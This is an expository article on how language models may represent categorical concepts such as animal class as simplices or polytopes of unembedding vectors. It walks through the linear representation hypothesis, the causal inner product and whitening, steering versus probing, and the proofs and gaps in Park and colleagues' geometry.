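# Categorical concepts as simplices and polytopes in language models

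## What does it mean for a language model to represent a concept as a direction?

A categorical concept is a variable that takes exactly one of several values, such as the class of an animal, which may be mammal, bird or fish. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, want to know how the vectors that a language model computes represent such concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each value of the concept corresponds to a vector, and the whole concept to the figure with those vectors at its corners, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. This extends the older idea that a concept with two values corresponds to a direction.

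### From text to probabilities

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given an input text x, the layers of the network compute a context vector λ(x), which is the state of the final layer at the last token. Each token y in the vocabulary also has an unembedding vector γ(y) with the same number of coordinates. In the smallest LLaMA-2 model, which has seven billion parameters, the vocabulary contains 32,000 tokens and each vector has 4,096 coordinates.

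The dot product λ(x)·γ(y), the sum of the products of matching coordinates, is the token's logit. A logit is a raw score and can be any real number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

Because of that sum, the probability of any one token depends on the logits of all the others. The ratio of two probabilities does not, since both have the same denominator and it cancels. For "queen" and "king" this leaves

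log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·γ(queen) − λ(x)·γ(king) = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the two tokens. If "queen" has a logit of 5 and "king" a logit of 3, the log-odds are 2 and "queen" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "king", regardless of the other tokens' logits. The log-odds therefore depend on the context vector only through its dot product with one fixed vector, the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors.

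### Word pairs that share a direction

In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that in the word vectors of a recurrent neural network, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The general claim that networks represent features of their input as directions is now called the linear representation hypothesis. The name became common after Elhage and colleagues stated the claim in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

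The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. There are counterexamples to the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. Results on one dataset may not hold on another. For example, GloVe, an early and widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

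Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give a definition precise enough to test in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as a factor of the output that can be changed without changing anything else, and they specify a two-valued concept by pairs of words that differ only in that factor. For male⇒female, the pairs include ("man", "woman"), ("king", "queen") and ("actor", "actress"). The arrow fixes the sign, so female⇒male is the opposite direction. The concept has a linear representation if, for every pair, subtracting the male word's unembedding vector from the female word's gives a positive multiple of a single vector, γ̄.

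Substituting this into the log-odds identity gives α λ(x)·γ̄ for the log-odds of "queen" over "king", where α is a positive number specific to the pair. "Actress" over "actor" may have a different α, but γ̄ is the same. Since the definition allows any positive multiple, it fixes the direction of γ̄ but not its length. Assigning a definite length to the vector for a yes-or-no feature requires a further argument.

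Real vectors satisfy such a definition only approximately. To test how closely, Park and colleagues took 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, most of them from a standard analogy test, and estimated each concept's direction by averaging the vector differences within its word pairs. They then projected each pair's difference onto a direction computed from the other pairs, so that no pair influenced its own test, and compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the concept's own pairs aligned with the direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as ("bus", "seats").

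The samples are small because both words in a pair must be single tokens. The tokenizer splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector, and the male⇒female sample has only 11 pairs. Some tokens are also pieces of other words. The French word "bas", for example, also begins "basalt" and "basilica", which adds noise that can't be filtered out. Still, the result has held up on newer models. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of analysis on Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Male⇒female separated cleanly, and most contrasts between two languages separated partially. Closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish gave a weaker signal, but still a better one than random pairs.

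### Reading a concept and changing it

"The model represents gender as a direction" can mean two things. It can mean that an observer can read the concept from the context vector by taking its dot product with another vector, called a linear probe. Researchers call this probing. It can also mean that adding a vector to the context vector changes the concept in the output, which is called steering.

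The word-pair direction γ̄ is a probe. Park and colleagues took random passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia and computed the dot product of each context vector with the French⇒Spanish direction, which separated the two languages. As expected, the male⇒female direction did not separate them. A probe trained on labelled examples could partly measure gender instead of language if the French texts in its training data were mostly about men. A direction built from word pairs avoids this problem because it isn't computed from those texts.

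A good steering vector must also leave other concepts unchanged, but it cannot do this for every concept. Changing the output from English to French, for example, necessarily changes whether it is in English. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely, so that every combination of their values exists. Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word cannot be changed from English to both French and Russian at once.

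By the log-odds identity, adding c times a vector λ̄ to the context vector changes the log-odds within any male/female pair by a positive multiple of c λ̄·γ̄, where γ̄ is the male⇒female direction. The log-odds within an English/French pair change in the same way, with the English⇒French direction in place of γ̄. A steering vector for gender therefore needs a positive dot product with γ̄ and a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept causally separable from gender. These conditions do not require λ̄ to equal γ̄.

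Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a small example in which a feature's vector and the probe that measures the feature point in different directions. Suppose a network's state is the sum of a vector for "cat" and a vector for "happy", each scaled by how strongly the feature is present, and the two vectors are neither parallel nor perpendicular. Perfect probes still exist. The cat probe only has to be perpendicular to the happy vector, and the happy probe to the cat vector, so neither probe points along its own feature's vector.

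Reading a feature and changing it also provide different evidence. A successful probe shows that information is present in the state, but not that later computation uses it. A probe's result also depends heavily on how one words the feature. Lee and colleagues cite a small model trained on records of Othello games, in which linear probes for black and white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

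That example comes from the middle of a network, but the softmax argument applies only to the final layer, just before the unembedding vectors. Lee and colleagues point out that many papers use the argument to justify work on intermediate layers, where it proves nothing. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in those intermediate layers, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

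### Angles depend on the coordinates

It would be natural to measure how related two concepts are by the angle between their directions. There is an obstacle. Take any invertible matrix A and any constant vector β, and replace the vectors as follows:

g(y) = A γ(y) + β and ℓ(x) = A⁻ᵀ λ(x),

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The new logit is ℓ(x)·g(y) = λ(x)·γ(y) + λ(x)·A⁻¹β. In the dot product the inverse undoes A, and what remains is the old logit plus a term that does not involve y. That term raises every token's logit by the same amount, so it cancels in the softmax and every output probability stays exactly as it was. More recent work in the same line, such as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), starts from this invariance.

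For example, in two dimensions, we can double the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halve the first coordinate of every context vector without changing any dot product between the two kinds of vector. But the unembedding differences (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were perpendicular, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are about 53 degrees apart. Training adjusts the vectors only through the probabilities, which depend on these dot products, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over the other. The angle between the stored vectors therefore need not mean anything.

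Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort geometric properties by the changes of coordinates that preserve them. Every invertible change keeps collinear points collinear and preserves the dimension of a subspace. Only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling preserve angles, and rescaling changes lengths. They also note that probes and displacements transform differently, one by A and the other by A⁻ᵀ, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. An invertible change of coordinates therefore preserves the number of dimensions that a figure with given corners fills, but it may not keep equal sides equal.

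### The causal inner product and whitening

Measuring angles between vectors requires choosing an inner product, which is a rule that multiplies two vectors to give a number and so determines whether they are perpendicular. Park and colleagues based their choice on meaning, requiring that causally separable concepts be represented by perpendicular vectors. They call any inner product with this property a causal inner product.

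Finding a causal inner product by brute force would take the directions of thousands of concepts. A shortcut is to assume that causally separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, if you draw a token uniformly at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells you almost nothing about whether it is masculine or feminine in meaning. The draw is from the vocabulary because the two might well be correlated in running text. Mathematically, the assumption is that the steering vectors of two causally separable concepts have uncorrelated dot products with a random token's unembedding vector. If there are also enough mutually separable concepts to span the whole space, any causal inner product must belong to a family that involves the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, Cov(γ), which describes how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary.

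The family still has as many free parameters as the space has dimensions. The authors say openly that they have no principle for picking one member, and they take the simplest:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b.

One can get the same thing by changing coordinates and then using the ordinary dot product. The change is

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where E[γ] is the average unembedding vector. Statisticians call this whitening. If the tokens form a cloud shaped like a tilted cigar, whitening moves the centre of the cloud to the origin and then stretches or squeezes it along the cigar's own axes until the spread is equal in all directions. The matching change for context vectors is ℓ(x) = Cov(γ)^(1/2) λ(x), so by the argument above the model's probabilities do not move.

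Whitening also makes the vector for reading a concept the same as the vector for changing it. Under the causal inner product, the steering vector for a concept with direction γ̄ is Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄. In whitened coordinates this becomes Cov(γ)^(1/2) Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄ = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) γ̄, which is also what the word-pair direction becomes. It therefore makes sense to speak of "the" representation of a concept.

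Under the estimated causal inner product, most pairs of the 27 concepts tested in LLaMA-2 were nearly perpendicular. The overlaps were mostly among the verb forms and among the languages, as expected. The advantage over the ordinary dot product was less clear than the theory suggests. In LLaMA-2, the ordinary dot product also did fairly well, possibly because training had left the cloud of vectors roughly round. In Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, only the causal inner product picked out the related concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique by Golechha and colleagues, is the main source of doubts about how much near-perpendicularity after whitening proves.

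The steering experiments supported the predictions. For fifteen sentence openings that call for the word "king", adding the male⇒female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and barely changed the log-odds of "King" over "king". After "Long live the", the most likely next token changed from "king" to "queen" as the added vector grew, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

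But log-odds within chosen pairs are a weak test, because they can change exactly as intended while both words lose probability to a third. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, make this criticism of the earlier work in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* and show the problem in Gemma-3-4B. They gave the model a sentence ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and" and added a probe meant to turn "maintain" into "maintains". Partway through the change, a good deal of the probability went to the unrelated word "to". They think the mistake is adding a probe directly to a context vector, since the two belong to different spaces.

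### Why one axis cannot hold three values

Word pairs suit concepts with two natural poles, but many concepts have no such poles. Truthfulness, an example in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), does not correspond to any pairs of single tokens. Even when a pair exists, its words may differ in several concepts at once. Being an animal has no opposite word, and the class of an animal has too many values for a pair. In slides for a 2024 workshop, Park, Choe and colleagues described the challenge they faced as the fact that a linear direction can encode only a binary concept.

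If mammal, bird and fish are placed on a single axis at positions 0, 1 and 2, and the tokens of the three classes differ in nothing else, then bird lies between the other two and mammal is twice as far from fish as from bird, even though the classes have no such natural order.

Pushing the context vector a distance t along the axis adds 0 to the mammal logits, t to the bird logits and 2t to the fish logits. The log-odds of bird over mammal therefore change by t, and those of bird over fish by −t, so no push in either direction can raise the odds of bird over both mammal and fish. Reordering the classes creates the same problem for whichever class is now in the middle, and putting two classes at the same point makes them impossible to tell apart along the axis.

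A second dimension removes the difficulty. If the three classes are at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, a push toward any corner raises that class relative to both of the others by the same amount. The triangle still contains the contrasts between pairs of classes. Its three sides are the vectors mammal⇒bird, bird⇒fish and fish⇒mammal, which sum to zero.

The language directions in LLaMA-2 hint at a figure of this kind. English⇒French overlaps strongly with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, which also involve French, and is nearly perpendicular to German⇒Spanish, which involves neither English nor French. Similarly, edges of a regular tetrahedron that share a corner meet at 60 degrees, and opposite edges are perpendicular. This is weak evidence at best, because the differences between any four mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length would show the same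 pattern.

### Polytopes and simplices

Some vocabulary from geometry is needed to go beyond triangles. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all, convex meaning that the straight segment between any two points of the region stays inside it. For nails in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A polytope is the convex hull of finitely many points, and its corners are its vertices. Squares, cubes and pyramids are all polytopes. (Interpretability researchers also use "polytope" for the regions of input space on which a ReLU network, one whose units output zero for negative inputs, is linear, which is a different idea.)

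Points are affinely independent if none of them lies in the flat space that passes through the others. Three points are affinely independent if they are not on one line, and four are if they are not in one plane. A simplex is a polytope whose vertices are affinely independent. A simplex with k vertices has k − 1 dimensions, so two vertices give a segment, three a triangle, four a tetrahedron, and so on in higher dimensions. A square is a polytope but not a simplex, because its four corners lie in one plane. The sides of a simplex can have different lengths, so a long, thin triangle is still a simplex.

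Any point in a polytope is a weighted average of the vertices, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. In a simplex, each point has only one set of such weights, called its barycentric coordinates. In a triangle with corners mammal, bird and fish, the mammal corner has coordinates (1, 0, 0), the midpoint of the side between mammal and bird has (½, ½, 0), and the centre has (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). In a square, the weights are not always unique. The centre is the midpoint of either pair of opposite corners, so one cannot recover from its position alone which corners were averaged.

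Softmax probabilities define a weighted average of the unembedding vectors, with each token's vector weighted by that token's probability. As Park and colleagues note in the 2026 paper, this average must lie in the convex hull of all the unembedding vectors, because probabilities are never negative and sum to one. The hull is a polytope, and each of its vertices is some token's unembedding vector. Because there are many more tokens than dimensions, it cannot be a simplex with a vertex for every token.

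In the 2024 paper, Park and colleagues define the polytope of a categorical concept as the convex hull of one vector per value. The polytope for {mammal, bird, fish} therefore has only three vertices, in a space of thousands of dimensions. Each vertex is a specific point, so defining it requires a length as well as a direction.

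## How does a yes-or-no feature get a vector with a definite length?

The corners of the triangle for {mammal, bird, fish} should be vectors for the yes-or-no features is_mammal, is_bird and is_fish. These vectors cannot be found from word pairs, which suit a binary contrast, a choice between two named values such as male and female. A binary feature is true if the output has an attribute and false if it does not. Binary features such as is_animal, or Lee and colleagues' example of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, have no natural opposite.

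Word pairs also determine only a direction, and directions without lengths cannot be added. For example, a step north plus a step east leads exactly north-east only if the steps are equally long. Directions cannot serve as vertices either, because the shape of a triangle with one vertex along each of three directions depends on which points are chosen.

Park and colleagues address both problems in the 2024 paper. They define a concept as any hidden variable that depends on the context and influences the output, so is_animal qualifies without word pairs. They assign each attribute w the set Y(w) of tokens that have it. For example, Y(mammal) contains "dog", "cats" and "Tiger".

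### What the vector must leave unchanged

They start from the earlier definition, which requires a steering vector to leave every causally separable concept unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* calls this condition causal selectivity. It is too weak for is_animal, because the contrast mammal⇒bird is not causally separable from is_animal, since every mammal is an animal. A vector that made animals more likely and also raised the probability of mammals relative to birds would therefore meet the condition, although it mixes two concepts.

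To exclude such vectors, Park and colleagues introduce subordination. An attribute z is subordinate to w if every token with z also has w, that is, if Y(z) ⊆ Y(w). A concept with several values is subordinate to another concept if all its values are subordinate to the same value of the other. Parrot⇒eagle is subordinate to {mammal, bird, fish}, since parrots and eagles are both birds. Dog⇒eagle is not subordinate to bird⇒mammal, since dogs are mammals and eagles are birds. Car⇒flower is subordinate to is_animal, since neither cars nor flowers are animals.

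In the strengthened definition, a vector ℓ̄_W represents a binary concept W if, for every context vector ℓ and every positive number α,

P(W = 1 | ℓ + αℓ̄_W) > P(W = 1 | ℓ), and

P(Z | ℓ + αℓ̄_W) = P(Z | ℓ) for every concept Z that is causally separable from W or subordinate to it.

The equality means that the odds between "dog" and "eagle" stay fixed, or equivalently, that the probability of "dog" given that the output is one of the two stays fixed. Their plain probabilities cannot stay fixed, because both words become more likely when animals do. Park and colleagues use this reading in their proofs. They also take word-pair contrasts such as male⇒female to have no subordinate concepts, so the new definition is equivalent to the old one for these contrasts.

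### Why every animal token has the same projection

Let g(y) be the whitened unembedding vector of token y, and let w be the attribute "animal". Suppose a vector u of length one represents is_animal exactly. The theorem is that, for a suitable choice of origin, u·g(y) equals the same positive constant b_w for every animal token y and 0 for every other token.

Park and colleagues' conference slides use the example input "I have a", with the possible next tokens "flower", "car", "tiger" and "dog". Adding αu to the context vector changes the logit of each token y by α u·g(y), so the proof reduces to comparing these dot products.

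Take "dog" and "tiger" first. The choice between them is subordinate to is_animal, so adding αu must not change their odds. The log-odds of "dog" over "tiger" are ℓ·(g(dog) − g(tiger)) before the addition, and

ℓ·(g(dog) − g(tiger)) + α u·(g(dog) − g(tiger))

after it. The two are equal only if u·g(dog) = u·g(tiger). The same argument works for any two animal tokens, so all of them have the same dot product with u, say c₁. It also works for "flower" and "car", or any other two tokens that are not animals, so all of those share a value c₀.

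The odds that the output is an animal are the sum of exp(ℓ·g(y)) over the animal tokens divided by the same sum over all other tokens. Adding αu to ℓ multiplies every term in the numerator by exp(αc₁) and every term in the denominator by exp(αc₀), so the odds change by a factor of exp(α(c₁ − c₀)). Since the definition requires animals to become more likely, c₁ must be greater than c₀, and the difference c₁ − c₀ is b_w.

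The last step moves the origin by subtracting c₀u from every unembedding vector. Shifting them all by the same vector leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because u·u = 1, the subtraction lowers every token's dot product with u by c₀, leaving b_w for animal tokens and 0 for all others.

This fixes the origin only along u. If the space has d coordinates and d features have linearly independent directions, the requirements on the origin are d linear equations in d unknowns, so exactly one origin satisfies them all. In practice, Park and colleagues use the average unembedding vector, which whitening already moves to zero. This origin is slightly off because the average includes the animals. If a share p of the vocabulary has the attribute, non-members project to −p·b_w instead of 0, and members to (1 − p)·b_w instead of b_w. For an attribute that covers one token in a hundred, the error is a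 hundredth of b_w.

The comparison between tokens no longer involves the context vector ℓ, so whether a feature has an exact representation depends only on the unembedding vectors. We can therefore look for such a representation in the vocabulary without running the model on any text.

### Fixing the length

Geometrically, the theorem places the tokens on two parallel hyperplanes, flat slices with one dimension fewer than the whole space. The non-animals lie on a hyperplane through the origin, and the animals on another at distance b_w from it. Park and colleagues define the vector representation of the feature as

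ℓ̄_w = b_w u,

which has the direction of u and length b_w. It starts at the origin, crosses the gap at a right angle and ends on the animals' hyperplane. The point where it ends is the vertex.

With this length, the dot product of ℓ̄_w with a member token is b_w². If b_w is 3, for example, a member's dot product with u is 3, and its dot product with ℓ̄_w is 9. Dividing by the squared length of ℓ̄_w gives the normalised projection,

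ℓ̄_w·g(y) / ‖ℓ̄_w‖²,

which is 1 for every member and 0 for every non-member, whatever b_w is. Experimenters can therefore compare features of different lengths on the same scale. (The paper is inconsistent here. One of its appendices writes b_w for the dot product and another writes b_w², which is the correct value for a vector of this length.)

It is tempting to take a long vector as a sign that the model represents a concept strongly. In whitened coordinates this would be a mistake. Whitening gives the tokens a variance of one along every direction, including u. A quantity that takes one value for a share p of the tokens, and another value b_w lower for the rest, has variance p(1 − p)b_w². Setting this equal to one gives

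b_w = 1 / √(p(1 − p)).

If an attribute is represented exactly, its vector would have a length of about 10 when one token in a hundred has the attribute, and about 100 when one in ten thousand does. Two attributes shared by the same number of tokens would have vectors of the same length, whatever the attributes mean. If the projections scatter around the two averages, some of the variance comes from that scatter, so the gap between the averages is smaller than the formula gives.

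### Contrasts as differences between features

Subtracting one feature vector from another gives a vector for the contrast between them. For mammal⇒bird, this vector is ℓ̄_bird − ℓ̄_mammal. If b_bird is 4 and b_mammal is 3, the dot products are as follows.

| Tokens | With ℓ̄_bird | With ℓ̄_mammal | With the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "parrot", "eagle" | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| "dog", "cat" | 0 | 9 | −9 |
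| "car", "flower" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the difference to the context vector raises the log-odds of any bird over any mammal by 25. The odds of "eagle" over "parrot" and of "cat" over "dog" do not change, so concepts subordinate to mammal⇒bird are unaffected. Concepts causally separable from it are also unaffected. For example, switching from singular to plural replaces "dog" with "dogs", and the odds between them stay the same because both are mammals. The difference therefore satisfies the strengthened definition, and the side of the triangle from the mammal corner to the bird corner represents mammal⇒bird.

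Directions would be enough for this particular result, although Park and colleagues write that they would not suffice for their results about differences. The vector 2ℓ̄_bird − ℓ̄_mammal has dot products of 32, −9 and 0 with the three groups of tokens, and it satisfies the definition just as well. The lengths matter when a third vector is involved. The difference ℓ̄_bird − ℓ̄_mammal is perpendicular to ℓ̄_animal, as Park and colleagues show in a separate theorem on hierarchies, but 2ℓ̄_bird − ℓ̄_mammal is not.

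### How realistic are the premises?

All this holds only if an exact representation exists, which is a severe requirement. It implies that "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog", so no member of a category can be more typical than another. It also means that u is perpendicular to the difference between any two animal tokens and between any two non-animal tokens. For Gemma-2B, with about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 coordinates, this gives nearly 256,000 equations in 2,048 unknowns. A nonzero u can satisfy them all only if the token vectors are arranged in a very special way.

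Park and colleagues accept this. They think gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training, is unlikely to produce exact representations. They expect members' projections to scatter around b_w and other tokens' projections around 0, with a spread small compared with b_w. Park, the first author, told critics on the forum LessWrong that the projections are "slightly dispersed" in practice. In the same reply, Park described the contribution as giving the vectors a magnitude, from which the polytopes follow.

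When the projections of animal tokens scatter, steering with the feature's vector also changes the odds between animals. Suppose that b_w is 3 and that the normalised projections of "dog" and "cat" are 1.1 and 0.9. Adding ℓ̄_animal then raises the log-odds of "dog" over "cat" by 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, which multiplies the odds by six. This unwanted change in log-odds is a fifth of the intended change between a typical animal and a typical non-animal. A feature can therefore separate animals from other tokens very well and still fall noticeably short of the definition.

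The proof also treats every pair of tokens as a concept, including pairs such as "France" and "running" that aren't a natural contrast. It doesn't use the meaning of Y(w). Subordination is just set inclusion, so {"dog", "sandwich", "running"}, an example from Park's reply, is subordinate to any larger set containing those three words. The theorem would apply to such a set if a suitable vector existed, so only measurements can connect these vectors with meaning.

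Another difficulty is that a token's membership in Y(w) doesn't depend on context. "Bat" is an animal in some texts and sports equipment in others, but it has only one unembedding vector. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, avoided this problem in their tests by excluding ambiguous words. They describe the dot products in the ideal geometry as "clean membership readouts" and regard the geometry of real models as an approximation of that ideal.

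Many concepts do not correspond to any set of tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* gave truthfulness as a concept without word pairs. Truthfulness has no token set either, since "Paris" can complete a true sentence or a false one. A name that spans several tokens cannot belong to a token set, because it has no unembedding vector of its own. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* that this excludes "Babe Ruth" from Y(baseball player), and it also excludes "Golden Gate Bridge" from any such set.

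Sakata and colleagues avoid this problem by working inside the network. For a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of", they use a linear map to approximate how the network computes the state for "Japan" in a later layer from the state at "Tokyo" in an earlier one. Inverting the map turns each parent category into a direction in the earlier layer. They tested the method on examples that the models had answered correctly in a multiple-choice quiz. In Llama 3.1 8B, the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's state was the right one 75% of the time, averaged over five subject areas. Subtracting the old parent's direction and adding a new one made the new parent more likely than the old in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random changes of the same size.

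Sakata and colleagues rescale every direction to length one. They choose separately how far to move a state along a direction, as a multiple of the state's length. Their method works for names of any number of tokens, but it doesn't provide the lengths that would make the directions vertices.

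## Why should the values of a category form a simplex?

Park and colleagues define the polytope representation of a category with k values as the convex hull of the values' vectors, ℓ̄₀ to ℓ̄ₖ₋₁.

The definition does not require the vectors to form a simplex, so that claim needs a separate argument. For {mammal, bird, fish, reptile}, the definition allows a tetrahedron, but also a square, a triangle with the fourth vector inside it, or four points on a line. It also covers categories that nobody would use, such as {dog, sandwich, running}.

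The simplex claim has become less prominent. In the first version of their paper, from June 2024, Park and colleagues stated it as a theorem in the main text and described simple categorical concepts as simplices in the abstract. The abstract of the version published at ICLR in 2025 mentions only polytopes, and the theorem is now a proposition in an appendix.

### The argument from free choice

Park and colleagues suggest that a category with k mutually exclusive values is "natural" if, for every probability distribution over those values, some context vector produces it. The proposition is that the k vectors of such a category form a simplex with k − 1 dimensions.

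Because the probabilities add up to one, a distribution over k values has k − 1 free numbers, such as the log-odds of each other value against a reference value such as mammal. Setting these numbers independently requires k − 1 independent directions. The convex hull of k points spans k − 1 independent directions only if it is a simplex.

For three values, Park and colleagues first suppose that the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lie on one line. A model that can reach every distribution must be able to make fish more likely while keeping the ratio of mammal to bird the same. No movement along the line does this, so the three vectors must form a triangle. In the triangle, moving toward the fish corner, perpendicular to the side between mammal and bird, has this effect. For more values, they argue by induction, using a direction toward each corner that is perpendicular to the flat space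 through all the other corners.

### Gaps in the proof

No category meets the premise if it is taken literally. The exponential function is always positive, so a probability of exactly zero for fish would need a logit of minus infinity. For the same reason, as Park and colleagues note in their 2026 paper on softmax geometry, the probability-weighted average of the unembedding vectors must stay in the interior of their convex hull. The premise is easy to fix by restricting it to distributions in which every probability is positive, which are all the proof needs. Even then, "some context vector" in Gemma-2B means some list of 2,048 numbers, and the network may not compute that list for any text.

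A more serious gap is that Park and colleagues consider only moves along the line. The context vector can move in any of the 2,048 dimensions, so a suitable direction may exist elsewhere even if there is none along the line. They restrict the argument this way because they take moves along the line to be the ones that change the category's value, but that is part of what the theory is supposed to establish. The model's probabilities depend on the tokens' unembedding vectors, and a premise about probabilities constrains the feature vectors only through those unembedding vectors.

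The perpendicular direction can also fail. Suppose that the three vectors have length 1, that those for mammal and bird have a cosine of 0.6, and that the fish vector is perpendicular to both. The direction in the triangle that runs toward the mammal corner, perpendicular to the opposite side, is

ℓ̄_mammal − 0.8 ℓ̄_bird − 0.2 ℓ̄_fish.

With exact representations, adding it raises the mammal logits by 1 and lowers the bird logits by 0.8 and the fish logits by 0.2. The odds of fish over bird grow by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8, although they should stay fixed. The direction that keeps them fixed starts from the midpoint of the opposite side and is perpendicular to that side only in special cases, such as when all three vectors are perpendicular to one another. This direction also lies in the plane of the triangle, so the proposition still holds, but the reason given for it is wrong in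 general.

### What free choice requires of the tokens

The counting argument avoids these gaps if it is about tokens. Suppose each of the k values has one token, y₀ to yₖ₋₁. The log-odds of yᵢ over y₀ are ℓ·(g(yᵢ) − g(y₀)). As ℓ varies, these k − 1 log-odds can take every combination of values exactly when the k − 1 difference vectors are linearly independent, meaning that the k unembedding vectors are affinely independent. So the model can produce every positive distribution over the k tokens if and only if their unembedding vectors form a simplex.

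Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, study what goes wrong when the vectors are too flat. If "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" form a parallelogram, as the word-pair results suggest, then g(king) + g(woman) = g(queen) + g(man). The logits obey the same equation, and exponentiating gives

P(king)·P(woman) = P(queen)·P(man).

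Suppose "king" and "woman" should each have probability 0.4 as the next word. The left-hand side is then 0.16. But "queen" and "man" have at most 0.2 to share, so the product of their probabilities is at most 0.01, and no context vector gives this distribution. Adding dimensions doesn't help as long as the parallelogram remains.

Chang and McCallum gave GPT-2 a sentence about a jester who debates whether to bow to the woman or the king first and then decides. GPT-2 assigned "king" a probability of 0.70, "queen" 0.15 and "woman" only 0.05. Its four word vectors only roughly form a parallelogram, so the equation does not hold exactly. Chang and McCallum prove an approximate version for this case, showing that the unwanted words cannot have much lower logits than the wanted ones.

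Making any one value the most likely is a weaker ability than free choice, and it only requires each token's vector to be a corner of the convex hull. *Stolen Probability* (2020) proves that a word whose vector lies inside the hull can never be more probable than every word on the hull. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) calls such words unargmaxable and finds few of them in real models. A category can have a corner for every value without being a simplex. For example, with four tokens at the corners of a square, a model can bring any one of them arbitrarily close to certainty, but the product rule still constrains their probabilities.

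Gemma-2B cannot produce every possible distribution over its whole vocabulary, because such a distribution has nearly 256,000 free numbers and the model has only 2,048 coordinates with which to set them. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves a general version of this limit. If the table of true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each word, has a rank greater than d + 1, a softmax model with d coordinates must get the distribution wrong for some context. A distribution over a category with three or ten values has only two or nine free numbers.

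### Exact vectors are independent anyway

For the feature vectors themselves there is a shorter proof, which doesn't use free choice. If the features have exact representations with a common origin, ℓ̄ᵢ has a dot product of bᵢ² with each token of value i and 0 with every other token. Suppose that some combination of the vectors vanishes:

c₀ℓ̄₀ + c₁ℓ̄₁ + … + cₖ₋₁ℓ̄ₖ₋₁ = 0.

We can take the dot product of both sides with the unembedding vector of a token with value j. Since the values are exclusive, this token has no other value, and every term vanishes except cⱼbⱼ². So cⱼbⱼ² = 0, and because bⱼ is positive, cⱼ = 0. Repeating this for each value shows that all the coefficients are 0. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and hence affinely independent, so they are the corners of a simplex.

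Park and colleagues guarantee a common origin only for causally separable attributes, and mammal and bird are not causally separable. The proof can avoid this problem by replacing g(dog) with the difference g(dog) − g(car), where car is a word from outside the category. Shifting the origin moves both vectors equally, so it does not change their difference. This difference has a dot product of b² with the mammal vector and 0 with the bird and fish vectors, so the proof still holds.

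A category that covers the whole vocabulary, such as {animal, not animal}, leaves no word outside it. A weighted sum of its vectors can equal zero, as in this example, where the two vectors point in opposite directions. But the weights must all have the same sign, so they can't add up to zero, as affine dependence requires. The vectors therefore still form a simplex, with the origin inside it.

Feature vectors can form a simplex even when they fall far short of the definition. They are independent, and so form a simplex, if the average normalised projection of each value's tokens on that value's vector is larger than the averages for all the other values' tokens on the same vector added together, ignoring signs. With three values, an average of 1 for a vector's own tokens and 0.4 for each of the other two groups would be enough.

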